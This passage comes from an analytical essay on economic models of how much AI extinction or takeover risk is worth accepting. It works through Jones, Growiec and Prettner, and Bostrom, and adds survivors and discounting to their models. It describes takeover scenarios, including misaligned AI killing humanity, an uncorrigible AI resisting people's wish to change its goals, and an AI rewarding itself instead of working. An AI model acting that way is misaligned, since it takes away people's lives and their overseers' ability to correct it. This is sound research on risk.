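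The tables above use the 2023 working paper. Jones changed the richer model before publishing it as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). According to Houlden, a later version separates how much people discount their own future from how much the planner discounts future generations. The slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) summarise the published findings. The cutoff is 33 percent with logarithmic utility and "2% or less" with $\gamma$ at 2 or 3, a little lower than in the working paper. If AI halves the death rate, even a planner with $\gamma = 3$ accepts a risk of about 25 percent, including when the social discount rate falls to zero.

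Houlden explains where the 25 percent comes from. Someone who discounts their own future at 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent annual chance of dying has 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years ahead. Halving the chance of dying raises this to 1/0.015 = 66.7. With utility at its ceiling in both cases, 50 years for certain is as good as a 75 percent chance of 66.7, so the most extinction risk worth taking is 25 percent.

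If $\gamma$ is 2, including survivors raises that figure to about 34 percent. Survivors who consume half as much as people do today get five sevenths of the maximum utility for 50 discounted years, which is equivalent to 35.7 years at maximum utility. If half of people survive, the expected value is 17.9 years, and the cutoff is 16.7/(66.7 − 17.9). Without the longer lives, a survival credit of about 0.37, like the one in the working paper's model, would raise a cutoff of 2 percent to only about 3 percent.

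### Survivors and spending on safety

Jones's later work has no survivors either. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that society will build AI and calculates how much it should spend on making AI safer. The paper models catastrophe as a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years, with nothing after it. When Gilson (2026) interviewed him about the paper, Jones described two worst cases, an engineered virus and a superintelligence, both of which killed everyone.

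In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at 10 million dollars. Even with no weight on future generations, he finds that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. When he varies the uncertain assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best level averages 8.1 percent, although it is zero in a third of them.

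Adding survivors could raise or lower this figure. If half of people survive a takeover and their remaining lives are worth five sixths of what they would be today, a takeover destroys 58 percent of the value of people's lives instead of all of it. If the baseline 1 percent is the risk of takeover, the best level of spending then falls from 15.8 to 10 percent of GDP. But Jones defines the 1 percent as a risk of extinction. If half of takeovers spare everyone, takeovers are twice as likely as extinction, so the expected loss is larger than in the original model and the best level of spending rises to 17.5 percent. Both figures assume that safety work prevents deadly and non-deadly takeovers equally well.

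Jones has to assume that society values avoiding extinction as the sum of the individual deaths avoided. The economist Judith Chevalier questions this in *Existential AI risk* (2025). She estimates that US spending on asteroid deflection implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for the end of the ten-year period. This might mean that people care less about extinction than the standard figures imply, or that they find tiny probabilities hard to judge. In a footnote, Chevalier calls localised AI disasters "completely plausible", but she doesn't model them.

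In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari asks about existential catastrophes "not ending in death", such as mass unemployment, concentrated economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment that people get from work. Only consumption and death affect utility in Jones's models. Unemployment would reduce some people's consumption, but people could suffer from concentrated power or the loss of fulfilling work while consuming as much as before.

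### What a survivor's life is worth

The calculations above value a survivor's life by applying Jones's utility function to half of today's consumption. With $\gamma = 2$, a year at today's consumption has utility 7 − 1 = 6 and a year at half of it has utility 7 − 2 = 5, so survivors keep five sixths of today's utility. Life has zero value at one seventh of today's consumption, where utility is 7 − 7 = 0. Other values of $\gamma$ give quite different answers. The dollar figures below use Jones's estimate that the average American consumes about 40,000 dollars a year.

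| Risk aversion, $\gamma$ | Utility kept at half of today's consumption | Consumption at which life has zero value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 88% | about $100 a year |
| 2 | 83% | about $5,700 a year |
| 3 | 75% | about $11,100 a year |

None of these zero points is convincing. Nobody could live on 100 dollars a year in the United States, while many people live on less than 5,700 dollars and plainly value their lives. Jones notes that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people live not much better than most people in history did. At a fiftieth of American consumption, the formula with $\gamma = 2$ scores a year of life at −43, which, taken literally, would mean that most human lives so far have been far worse than death.

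Jones fits the curve to a single point, the value of life at the American average, and uses it to work out what happens when people get richer. Adding survivors means using the curve at lower consumption, where that one point does little to determine its shape. In a note to one of his graphs, Jones gives a reason to doubt the curve there, which he credits to the economist Sherwin Rosen. A year of life shouldn't be worth less than the consumption in it, because anyone would give up that consumption to have the year. With $\gamma = 2$, the formula breaks this rule below two sevenths of today's consumption, and with $\gamma = 3$ it does so below 48 percent. Half of today's consumption is therefore just inside the range where the formula makes sense, and it would be unwise to use the formula for levels much lower than that.

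The value of a year of life relative to consumption is also uncertain. Jones's 2025 paper puts American consumption at 56,000 dollars instead of 40,000, so a year of life worth 250,000 dollars equals about 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6. With $\gamma = 2$, survivors on half of today's consumption would then keep 78 percent of today's utility instead of 83 percent, and the zero point would rise from 14 to 18 percent of today's consumption.

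"Half of today's consumption" means half of the American average, or about 20,000 dollars a year, which is more than most of the world's people consume now. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that people in poorer countries might tolerate more risk from AI because extra money is worth more to them. If an AI gave every survivor the same allowance, people in those countries would also have less to fear from a takeover, at least in terms of consumption.

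But a survivor's consumption could stay the same while almost everything else about their life changed. The value of life in these models comes from what Americans spend on safety. Those Americans can change jobs, move house, vote and sue, and they expect to keep doing so. The constant $\bar{u}$ includes everything they value about being alive apart from how much they consume. Keeping $\bar{u}$ at 7 for survivors therefore assumes that life under a hostile AI is as free and secure as life in the United States today, only poorer.

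The constant $\bar{u}$ need not stay fixed. Houlden reports a suggestion from the economist Philip Trammell that it might rise over time as new medicines and other products make a better life possible. A loss of freedom could lower it. Suppose that, with $\gamma = 2$, AI rule lowers $\bar{u}$ from 7 to 5 and also halves consumption. A survivor's year is then worth 3, half as much as a year today. In the simple model with an annual risk of 1 percent, the acceptable takeover risk falls from 8.6 to 6.7 percent, so the loss of freedom cancels nearly half of the increase from adding survivors. The value of 5 is arbitrary, and the evidence on what people pay to avoid dying can't supply a better number, because those people didn't have to give up their freedom to stay alive.

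Part of the loss of security is easier to quantify. An AI that spares people at first might kill them later, and the richer model can treat this risk as a higher death rate. If survivors on half of today's consumption faced an extra 2 percent annual risk of the AI killing everyone, the survivor payoff with $\gamma = 2$ would fall from 250 to 125. The cutoff for an AI that brings growth but not longer lives would then drop from 7.7 to 6 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when nobody survives. This adjustment counts only the years people would lose. Fear of living at the AI's mercy would also lower the value of the years they had, which neither the adjustment nor consumption captures.

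## Growiec and Prettner's takeover that kills only after decades of growth

One of the outcomes Growiec and Prettner study is an AI that lets people live at first and kills them later, so they don't need an extra death rate to represent it. Their planner may get decades of very fast growth before everyone dies, and those decades count as a gain.

### Two routes to doom

In the April 2026 version of Growiec and Prettner's paper, the future branches four times. If transformative AI never arrives, the economy carries on much as before. If it arrives and people keep the important decisions for themselves, growth picks up but doesn't explode. If the AI takes over and is misaligned, humanity goes extinct. An aligned AI that takes over leads to "cornucopia", but only if it is also corrigible, meaning that it corrects its goals when circumstances change or new facts show they were mistaken.

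An AI that is aligned but not corrigible gives people a good life for a while. In one of the paper's examples, rapid growth under the AI causes severe climate change. People would want to change course once the danger was obvious, but the AI would resist because it still had its original goals.

The same p(doom) can therefore combine very different chances of immediate and delayed doom. When every branch has a probability of one half, the p(doom) of about 19 percent consists of a 12.5 percent chance of immediate doom and a 6.25 percent chance of delayed doom. In another illustrative case, AI is certain to arrive but less likely to take over, and the chance of immediate doom is 9 percent and that of delayed doom 10.5 percent. The total is almost the same, but a planner who values the years before a delayed doom would find the second case less bad.

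The paper lists five ways for a takeover to fail. The AI might not care about people. It might pursue a measure of human welfare that is too narrow, or one that is too wide. Side effects of growth might build up until they endanger everyone. Or the AI might stop working, for example because it found a way to reward itself without doing its job, leaving people to rebuild an economy they no longer understand.

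At least two of these failures could leave people alive. The side effects include loss of purpose and social ties, and Growiec and Prettner compare a permanently incapacitated humanity to animals in a zoo. After a shutdown, people might fall back on primitive technology amid violent conflict, which Growiec and Prettner say may or may not threaten humanity's existence. Although permanent disempowerment counts as doom, the welfare calculations still set people's welfare to zero once doom arrives, so if doom is delayed, only the years before it add value.

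### The tolerated risk of immediate extinction

The planner compares a world without a takeover, where consumption grows 1.75 percent a year, with a takeover that raises growth to 30 percent if it goes well. With a 3 percent discount rate and logarithmic utility ($\theta = 1$), the planner accepts up to a 45 percent chance that the AI kills everyone immediately. At $\theta = 1.5$, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent. Their tables include $\theta$ values of 1 and below partly to represent leaders who are unusually willing to gamble.

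At $\theta = 2$ the limit is about 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000. Growiec (2026) presented this as the baseline result in February, in seminar slides titled *The Economics of Transformative AI*. By April the baseline was $\theta = 1.5$, and that change alone made the headline figure about 240 times larger.

The limits vary so much because the planner starts out extremely rich. The authors use the utility function

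$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

where $C$ is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. A person at the minimum has a utility of zero, the same as a dead person. Working backwards from the published cutoffs gives a value for today's consumption of 47,000 times the minimum. That looks like a yearly figure in dollars, with the minimum set at one dollar.

With $\theta = 1.5$, utility cannot exceed 2, and a year at today's consumption already provides 1.99. Infinite wealth would add less than half a percent to the value of a year, while extinction would eliminate that value.

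The 0.28 percent cutoff also depends on the growth rate assumed for futures without a takeover. The calculations use 1.75 percent for all of them, including those in which people have transformative AI and keep control of it. If AI under human control could raise growth to 5 percent, the cutoff would fall to 0.17 percent.

### Fifty good years first

In this scenario, the AI starts out aligned but might turn out not to be corrigible, in which case everyone dies after 50 years. At $\theta = 1.5$, the planner tolerates a 1.24 percent chance of this, compared with 0.28 percent for immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts any probability of it. At $\theta = 2$, the planner never builds the AI, but only because the model also includes a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, which is too high for this planner on its own.

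In the logarithmic case, the planner again accepts any risk, because 50 years of 30 percent growth followed by extinction is worth 426 on the model's scale, while an endless future of ordinary growth is worth 378. According to the February slides, the break-even point is about 42 years of rapid growth.

The rise at $\theta = 1.5$ has a different explanation. Since utility is almost at its ceiling in every year, each year is worth about the same before discounting. The loss from dying in year $T$ is then simply the share of the discounted future that comes after $T$, which is $e^{-\rho T}$. With $W_B$ again standing for the value of the good years, the cutoff is

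$$p^* = \frac{W_A-W_0}{W_A-W_B} \approx e^{\rho T}\left(1-\frac{W_0}{W_A}\right)$$

so the delay multiplies the zero-payoff cutoff by about $e^{\rho T}$. At 3 percent and 50 years, the multiplier is 4.5. The other columns of the authors' tables give a way to check this.

| Discount rate | Tolerated risk, immediate extinction | Tolerated risk, extinction after 50 years | Ratio | $e^{50\rho}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
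| 0.2% | 0.077% | 0.085% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.215% | 0.353% | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 0.280% | 1.24% | 4.44 | 4.48 |
| 5% | 0.277% | 3.34% | 12.0 | 12.2 |

The small gaps between the last two columns come mostly from the extra 0.003 percent risk. At a discount rate of 1 percent, fifty good years raise the tolerated risk by less than two thirds, and at a rate of 0.2 percent they barely raise it.

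The survival credit is $k = 1 - e^{-\rho T}$. Fifty years are worth 78 percent of an aligned future at a 3 percent discount rate, 39 percent at a 1 percent rate, and 10 percent at a 0.2 percent rate.

The rapid growth before extinction barely affects the tolerated risk. If consumption stayed at today's level for all fifty years, the tolerated risk would fall only from 1.24 percent to roughly 1.23 percent. The planner accepts this much risk because people would still live for those fifty years, and the discount rate gives the following centuries little weight.

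The same arithmetic explains the paper's surprising result that the planner with $\theta = 1.5$ still builds the AI when extinction is certain to follow a takeover, as long as extinction is at least 196 years away. With discounting at 3 percent, everything after year 196 has 0.28 percent of the total weight, which equals the risk of immediate extinction that this planner would accept.

Growiec and Prettner also try a version with no fixed date, in which the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption. They conclude that with $\theta = 1.5$ the planner would never build the AI. That is slightly too strong, because if the risk rises slowly enough, the result is almost as good as cornucopia, which the planner prefers to not building it. The planner must therefore accept some risk, and an approximate calculation puts the limit at a starting risk of 0.004 percent a year.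 With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a risk that starts at 0.9 percent a year and leaves humanity about 52 years on average.

### Whether 3 percent is the right rate

Much depends on the discount rate $\rho$, which *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives from the risk of dying. A selfish person discounts the future because they might die, either individually or through human extinction. A planner for a population of constant size discounts only for the risk of extinction, since births replace the people who die.

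If the planner discounted the future only because humanity might die out, a discount rate of 3 percent would imply that humanity already faced a 3 percent chance of extinction each year and could expect to last about 33 years. In the p(doom) paper, Growiec and Prettner think natural risks alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years. A planner who discounted only for those risks would have a rate close to zero, and the fifty-year delay would be worth almost nothing.

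Growiec and Prettner note that macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of around 5 percent, but economists choose such rates to match interest rates and investment. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh accepts rates of 3 to 5 percent for comparing incomes but doubts that they are appropriate for valuing the survival of future generations. He points out that at 5 percent, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today.

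Another problem is Growiec and Prettner's suggestion that extra aversion to extinction would act like a higher discount rate. Raising the rate from 3 to 5 percent hardly changes the tolerated risk of immediate extinction, but it nearly triples the tolerated risk of extinction in fifty years, from 1.24 to 3.34 percent. Their suggestion therefore implies that a planner more averse to extinction than the model assumes would accept a greater risk of it. *The Paradox of Doom* describes a related effect, in which people who come to see extinction as more likely grow more impatient and have less incentive to prevent it.

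The increase from 0.28 to 1.24 percent is weak evidence for accepting a higher risk of takeover when the payoff is positive, because most of the increase comes from a rate that many people would reject for this purpose.

### Survivors of an immediate takeover

A survivor payoff doesn't depend on discounting in this way, because survivors can live indefinitely. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over immediately, but each person has a chance $s$ of being left with the life they would have had without AI, including ordinary economic growth. Growiec and Prettner don't consider this case, so the figures below come from an extension of their model. The figures assume $\theta = 1.5$, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth under an aligned AI.

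| Chance of survival, $s$ | Highest acceptable risk of takeover | Highest acceptable risk of extinction* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 0.56% | 0.28% |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 0.99 | 22% | 0.22% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

*Reading $s$ as the chance that everyone survives.

If a takeover spares half of humanity, the takeover cutoff only doubles from a very small number. The planner would have to be almost certain that people would survive for the cutoff to reach the p(doom) figures that AI company leaders give. The acceptable risk of extinction hardly changes until $s$ is very close to 1. With these settings, survivors keep 99.7 percent of what an aligned AI would have given them, so the planner cares almost only about whether people live. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction itself at 1 percent should refuse to build the AI at every value of $s$ in the table.

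Even if the AI held survivors permanently at a hundredth of today's consumption, the formula would still assign each year of their lives 96 percent of today's utility. With a 50 percent chance of survival, the takeover cutoff would fall only from 0.56 to 0.54 percent. With a 99 percent chance, it would fall from 22 to 5 percent, because the loss to survivors would then make up most of the expected loss from a takeover.

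### A year of life worth 430 years of consumption

It's hard to believe that someone who lost 99 percent of their income would lose only 4 percent of their welfare. The problem is the starting point of 47,000 times the minimum. With $\theta = 1.5$, that starting point makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption (20 million dollars if the 47,000 is in dollars), while Jones's evidence on what people pay to avoid death puts it at about six. With $\theta = 2$, the value rises to an absurd 47,000 years of consumption.

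Choosing a starting level that fits Jones's evidence, and keeping everything else in the model the same, gives very different cutoffs.

| Risk aversion, $\theta$ | Years of consumption a year of life is worth, published settings | Cutoff, published settings | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six | The same, if half survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 11 | 45% | 59% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% | 27% |
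| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% | 15% |

In the baseline case, this change raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction more than fiftyfold, while a 50 percent chance of survival only doubles it. With $\theta = 1.5$ and a takeover delayed until after fifty good years, the planner would tolerate a 68 percent chance of extinction instead of 1.24 percent.

Jones's evidence isn't decisive, because a utility function fitted to it undervalues the lives of poor people, as Jones's own model does. With $\theta = 1.5$, life would have no value at a sixteenth of today's consumption, or about 2,500 dollars a year on Jones's figures. Growiec and Prettner's settings avoid this problem, but they imply a planner who would give up almost anything for a tiny reduction in risk. A utility function with this shape can't easily value poor people's lives properly without also implying such extreme sacrifices.

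Still, they rely on that choice to conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid AI unless it was almost completely safe. Risk aversion of 1.5 does not by itself imply the published figure of 0.28 percent.

### Whether safety spending is still too low

Growiec and Prettner's other main conclusion concerns how much the world spends on reducing the existential risk from AI, which Growiec puts at "close to zero dollars" in a short summary of the paper. The paper cites an estimate of around 50 million dollars for 2020 and a count of about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. These figures are old, and Growiec and Prettner accept that the number of people has surely risen since.

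To estimate how much spending would be justified, Growiec and Prettner assume AI is coming anyway and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to guarantee cornucopia. They use logarithmic utility, which gives the lowest share of any case they consider realistic. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption.

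Consumption in the aligned future grows at 30 percent a year, so people who gave up 87.5 percent of it would be only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. Much of the willingness to pay therefore comes from the assumption of explosive growth. The figure is not an estimate of what people could afford to spend today, before that growth has begun.

Adding survivors lowers the figure less than one might expect. Suppose again that survivors get the life they would have had without AI.

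| Chance of survival | Share of consumption to remove a 10% takeover risk | Share to remove a 1% takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 10% |
| 1 | 61% | 9% |

Even if everyone were certain to survive a takeover, the planner would give up 9 percent of consumption each year to remove a 1 percent risk of one, because survivors would miss out on the explosive growth. If the 10 percent is a forecast of extinction rather than takeover, and only half of takeovers kill everyone, then the risk of takeover is 20 percent and the planner would give up 95 percent of consumption to remove it.

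In the delayed case too, a planner who is willing to build the AI still values reducing the risk. With logarithmic utility, the planner would build it even if extinction after fifty years were certain, but would also give up 55 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of that extinction.

These percentages are the most that the planner would pay to remove the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do, so they aren't recommended budgets. Jones's estimates of the best level of spending are lower partly because he assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk. Even with a generous payoff for survivors, there is still a case for spending more than a negligible amount, but how much more depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, which Growiec and Prettner's model leaves out.

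## Bostrom's life-expectancy test and his claim that 100% misalignment risk could be tolerable

Growiec and Prettner's planner mostly weighs consumption. The simplest test in Bostrom's working paper counts only years of life, and by that test a far higher risk is acceptable. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because without superintelligence people will keep dying of disease and old age.

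### Now or never

The test allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom gets the 40 years an average person has left by subtracting the world's median age (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. The 1,400 years come from assuming that everyone's death rate stays at a young adult's 0.07 percent a year, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400.

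If launching has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any $x$ below 97.1 percent. For example, a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people already have.

Bostrom also gives a version that includes quality of life. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching is then worthwhile when

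$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Doubling the quality of life therefore has the same effect on the cutoff as halving the death rate.

| Life expectancy after success | Cutoff, same quality of life | Cutoff, twice as good | Cutoff, ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The first row is for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years, perhaps because it can't stop ageing.

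In comments on his LessWrong post of the paper, Bostrom says he picked the 1,400-year figure "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. On a podcast in November 2026, reported in IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, he called 1,200 to 1,400 years "maybe a quite conservative lower bound". The exact number makes little difference to this test. A life expectancy of 400 years gives a cutoff of 90 percent, and a million years gives 99.996 percent.

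Who gets the treatment matters more. If only one person in a hundred did and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and the cutoff would still be 25 percent. At that cutoff, the other 99 would face a 25 percent risk of death for no benefit to themselves.

### What it takes to reach 100 percent

The 97.1 percent cutoff is for the risk of extinction. Bostrom's remark that the tolerable risk of misalignment is "plausibly as high as 100% with the given assumptions" depends on some people surviving. In support, he cites an essay by the AI forecaster Katja Grace, two forum comments by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Greenblatt's notes on fatalities. The paper gives no figure of its own for the chance of survival and doesn't discuss how long survivors would live.

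Both numbers are necessary to check the remark. With the survivor payoff $W_S$ measured in years, the test becomes

$$(1-p)\times 1400 + p\,s\,W_S \;\ge\; 40$$

If a takeover is certain, $p$ is 1 and the first term disappears, so the quality and length of life under an aligned AI no longer matter. The launch then breaks even only if $s\,W_S$ is at least 40 years, which means the survivors' extra years have to make up for all the years that the dead lose.

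The following figures apply this condition to Bostrom's numbers. They are not his results.

| Years a survivor can expect | Chance of survival needed to accept any risk | Takeover cutoff if half survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | no chance is high enough | 97.8% |
| 40 | 100% | 98.6% |
| 80 | 50% | 100% |
| 200 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,400 | 2.9% | 100% |

An AI that left people alone would belong in the 40-year row at best. A takeover that destroyed hospitals or farmland might belong in the 20-year row. So if survivors live ordinary lives, Bostrom's remark is true only when the AI is certain to spare everyone. A 50% chance of survival raises the cutoff by only 1.4 percentage points.

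If a misaligned AI gave survivors the same medicine as an aligned AI would, it could kill 97 percent of humanity and launching it would still pass Bostrom's life-expectancy test. If it killed half of humanity, the launch would pass only if the survivors lived another 80 years on average, twice the remaining life expectancy today.

A small chance of very long lives can raise the average to 80 years. Suppose half of humanity survives and there is a 3 percent chance that the AI shares its medicine with them. Their life expectancy is then 0.03 × 1,400 + 0.97 × 40 = 80.8 years, so the launch passes the test even if a takeover is certain. An AI that spared people because it cared about them a little might well share its medicine, since sharing it would probably use almost none of its resources. It would not have that reason if it spared them only because killing them wasn't worth the trouble. Still,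 the required chance is only about 3 percent, so "plausibly" seems fair on Bostrom's assumptions.

### How much depends on the distant years

The bar is so low because the test values a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom drops this assumption in his later models, where his medium discount rate $\rho$ is 3 percent. A life with a constant yearly death rate $m$ is worth $1/(m+\rho)$ discounted years. At 3 percent, a life expectancy of 40 more years is worth 18.2 discounted years, and one of 1,400 years is worth only 32.6. The now-or-never test gives quite different cutoffs with these values.

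| Discount rate | Cutoff, no survivors | Cutoff, half survive with ordinary lives | Cutoff, half survive with 1,400-year lives | Survival chance needed to accept any risk, 1,400-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 2.9% |
| 1.5% | 60.7% | 75.6% | 100% | 39% |
| 3% | 44.2% | 61.3% | 88.3% | 56% |

The cutoffs that assume no survivors match Bostrom's published results. At a 3 percent rate and with no safety progress, his planner launches immediately at 20 percent risk and never launches at 50 percent.

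At a 3 percent discount rate, Bostrom's claim that a 100 percent risk of misalignment could be tolerable requires much stronger assumptions. More than half of humanity would have to survive the takeover and get the full benefit of the AI's medicine, unless the AI also made survivors' lives better. If only half survived, even immortality would give people an average of 16.7 discounted years (half of 33.3), less than the 18.2 they have without AI.

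Bostrom's value for risk aversion over years of life ($\gamma$ = 0.26, from health economics), together with the 3 percent rate, raises the required chance of survival from 56 to 65 percent.

Discounting also changes whose decision could depend on whether people survive a takeover. Without it, the cutoff is already 97.1 percent, so survival matters only to someone who thinks a takeover is more likely than that. For someone who puts the risk at 99 percent, the chance of success adds 14 expected years of life, and survival after a takeover would have to add another 26 for launching to break even. If survivors had ordinary lives, about two thirds of people would need to survive. Some people are that pessimistic about takeover, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But as the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests, they don't expect survivors, so the survivor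 payoff gives them no reason to change their minds.

At a 3 percent discount rate, an even chance of surviving a takeover and then living an ordinary life raises the highest acceptable risk of takeover from 44 to 61 percent. Someone who thought a takeover was 50 percent likely would then launch instead of refusing.

The averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose a takeover is certain, the AI spares a random half of humanity, and each survivor gets 80 more years. Everyone can then expect 40 more years on average, which matches today's average. But a 20-year-old with 60 years left loses 20 of them, while a 75-year-old with 12 years left gains 28. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer earlier launches than people who are young and comfortable.

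### Killing 97 percent so that 3 percent can live

In footnote 21 of the paper, Bostrom lets P(doom) mean the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. The test gives everyone the launch doesn't kill a life expectancy of 1,400 years, so this wider definition assumes, though Bostrom doesn't say so, that survivors of a hostile takeover live as long as people under an aligned AI.

If they don't, the 97 percent cutoff can be badly wrong. Suppose the AI is certain to take over, kill half of humanity and leave the rest with ordinary lives. P(doom) is then 50 percent, far below the cutoff, but launching the AI cuts life expectancy from 40 years to 20.

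A commenter on Bostrom's forum post raises a moral objection to the same footnote. Killing 97 percent of people today to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years of life would raise average life expectancy from 40 to 42 years. The deal would therefore pass the test, but the commenter expects almost everyone would find it reprehensible.

Bostrom could answer that a 97 percent risk of extinction differs from certainly killing 97 percent of people and is less repellent, but the commenter argues that it is worse. Although the two are equally good for people alive today by the test's measure, the survivors of the mass killing could have children and rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody to do so. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the mass killing, and if the mass killing is horrible, the gamble must be too.

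In reply, Bostrom says the test shows only that launching raises life expectancy, and that it would be "highly misleading" to read it as showing that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The test leaves out the distribution of benefits and harms and the declining value of extra years, so the paper goes on to more complicated models. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are the same. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance still produces very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

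The first part of this reply describes the mathematics fairly, although the paper's table of cutoffs is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The later models don't remove the problem, however. The commenter points out that under these models, too, the best choice is to launch with a substantial risk remaining, 32 percent in one case, and that the same comparison with mass killing applies. Allowing for risk aversion lowers the number of people the deal could kill and still pass, but doesn't rule the deal out. With $\gamma$ at 0.26 and no discounting, the deal would pass if it killed up to 93 percent of people instead of 97. Adding the 3 percent discount rate lowers this to 35 percent, or about 2.8 billion people.

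The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is more promising, since many people think it is worse to kill than to take a risk that might lead to deaths. But this defence is weakest for the 100 percent remark. If a takeover is certain and 3 percent of people will survive it with 1,400-year lives, launching the AI is almost exactly the commenter's deal. The developers would know that their AI was going to kill 97 percent of humanity, and "allowing technological progress to continue" would be a strange way to describe launching it. The distinction helps more when the AI will probably turn out to be aligned.

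### What existing people care about

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, comments on the forum post that people alive today may care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that the paper does consider concern for other people. Wanting the best for one's children is a reason to prefer a later launch, but wanting one's parents to live is a reason to prefer an earlier one. As Häggström notes in *full speed ahead*, the paper considers concern only for people alive today, so a wish for humanity to continue still gets no weight.

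To add this wish to the test, suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as another 40 years of their own life. The status quo is then worth 80 years, success is worth 1,440, and extinction is worth zero. The cutoff falls only from 97.1 to 94.4 percent. It would fall to 50 percent if people valued humanity's survival as much as 1,320 years of their own lives. Kulveit's objection therefore makes little difference to the undiscounted test, because 1,400 years of life outweighs almost anything else. The objection matters more at a 3 percent discount rate, where the cutoff falls from 44 to 28 percent if people value humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own lives.

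Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objects to the person-affecting standard itself. He argues that if earlier generations had applied it, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under Bostrom's test, a generation with 40 years left to live should indeed accept a gamble with a 3 percent chance of 1,400-year lives, even though taking it would very probably end humanity.

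Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause". If critics object that the conclusions are reckless, he writes, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does say something close to this in the forum discussion, where he writes that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth studying separately. The paper also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It is fine to study one moral view at a time, but people could easily quote the 97 percent, and especially the 100 percent, without the conditions attached.

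Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom responds to a similar complaint from Kulveit that analysing the effects of a choice doesn't settle who should make it. A surgeon can work out a patient's odds and still leave the decision to the patient. That answers the charge that the analysis is paternalistic, but it doesn't rebut Häggström's demand for consent.

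### If future people count

In a 2026 Wired interview, quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, the journalist Steven Levy objects to Bostrom that if AI kills everyone, nobody else will ever be born. Bostrom answers that he has been very concerned about that, but that this paper asks what would be best for people alive now. On the forum, he says his planned analysis from the impersonal view "might never get done".

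Counting future people doesn't necessarily lower the cutoff in a choice between now and never. The formula is still $1-W_0/W_A$, but each value includes everyone who will ever live. If humanity could settle other star systems only with the help of superintelligence, $W_A$ might be thousands of times $W_0$, and the cutoff would be even closer to 100 percent than Bostrom's.

But the conditions for accepting a takeover that is certain to happen change a great deal. Suppose that without AI, ten billion people would live on Earth at any one time for the next million years. If a misaligned AI let the same number live there for just as long, the total years lived would be the same whether each person lived for 80 years or 1,400, because longer lives would leave room for fewer births. So the AI's medicine would no longer make up for a low chance of survival. Unless the survivors' lives were better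 than ours, the chance that the AI would let humanity continue would have to be 100 percent, instead of 2.9 percent.

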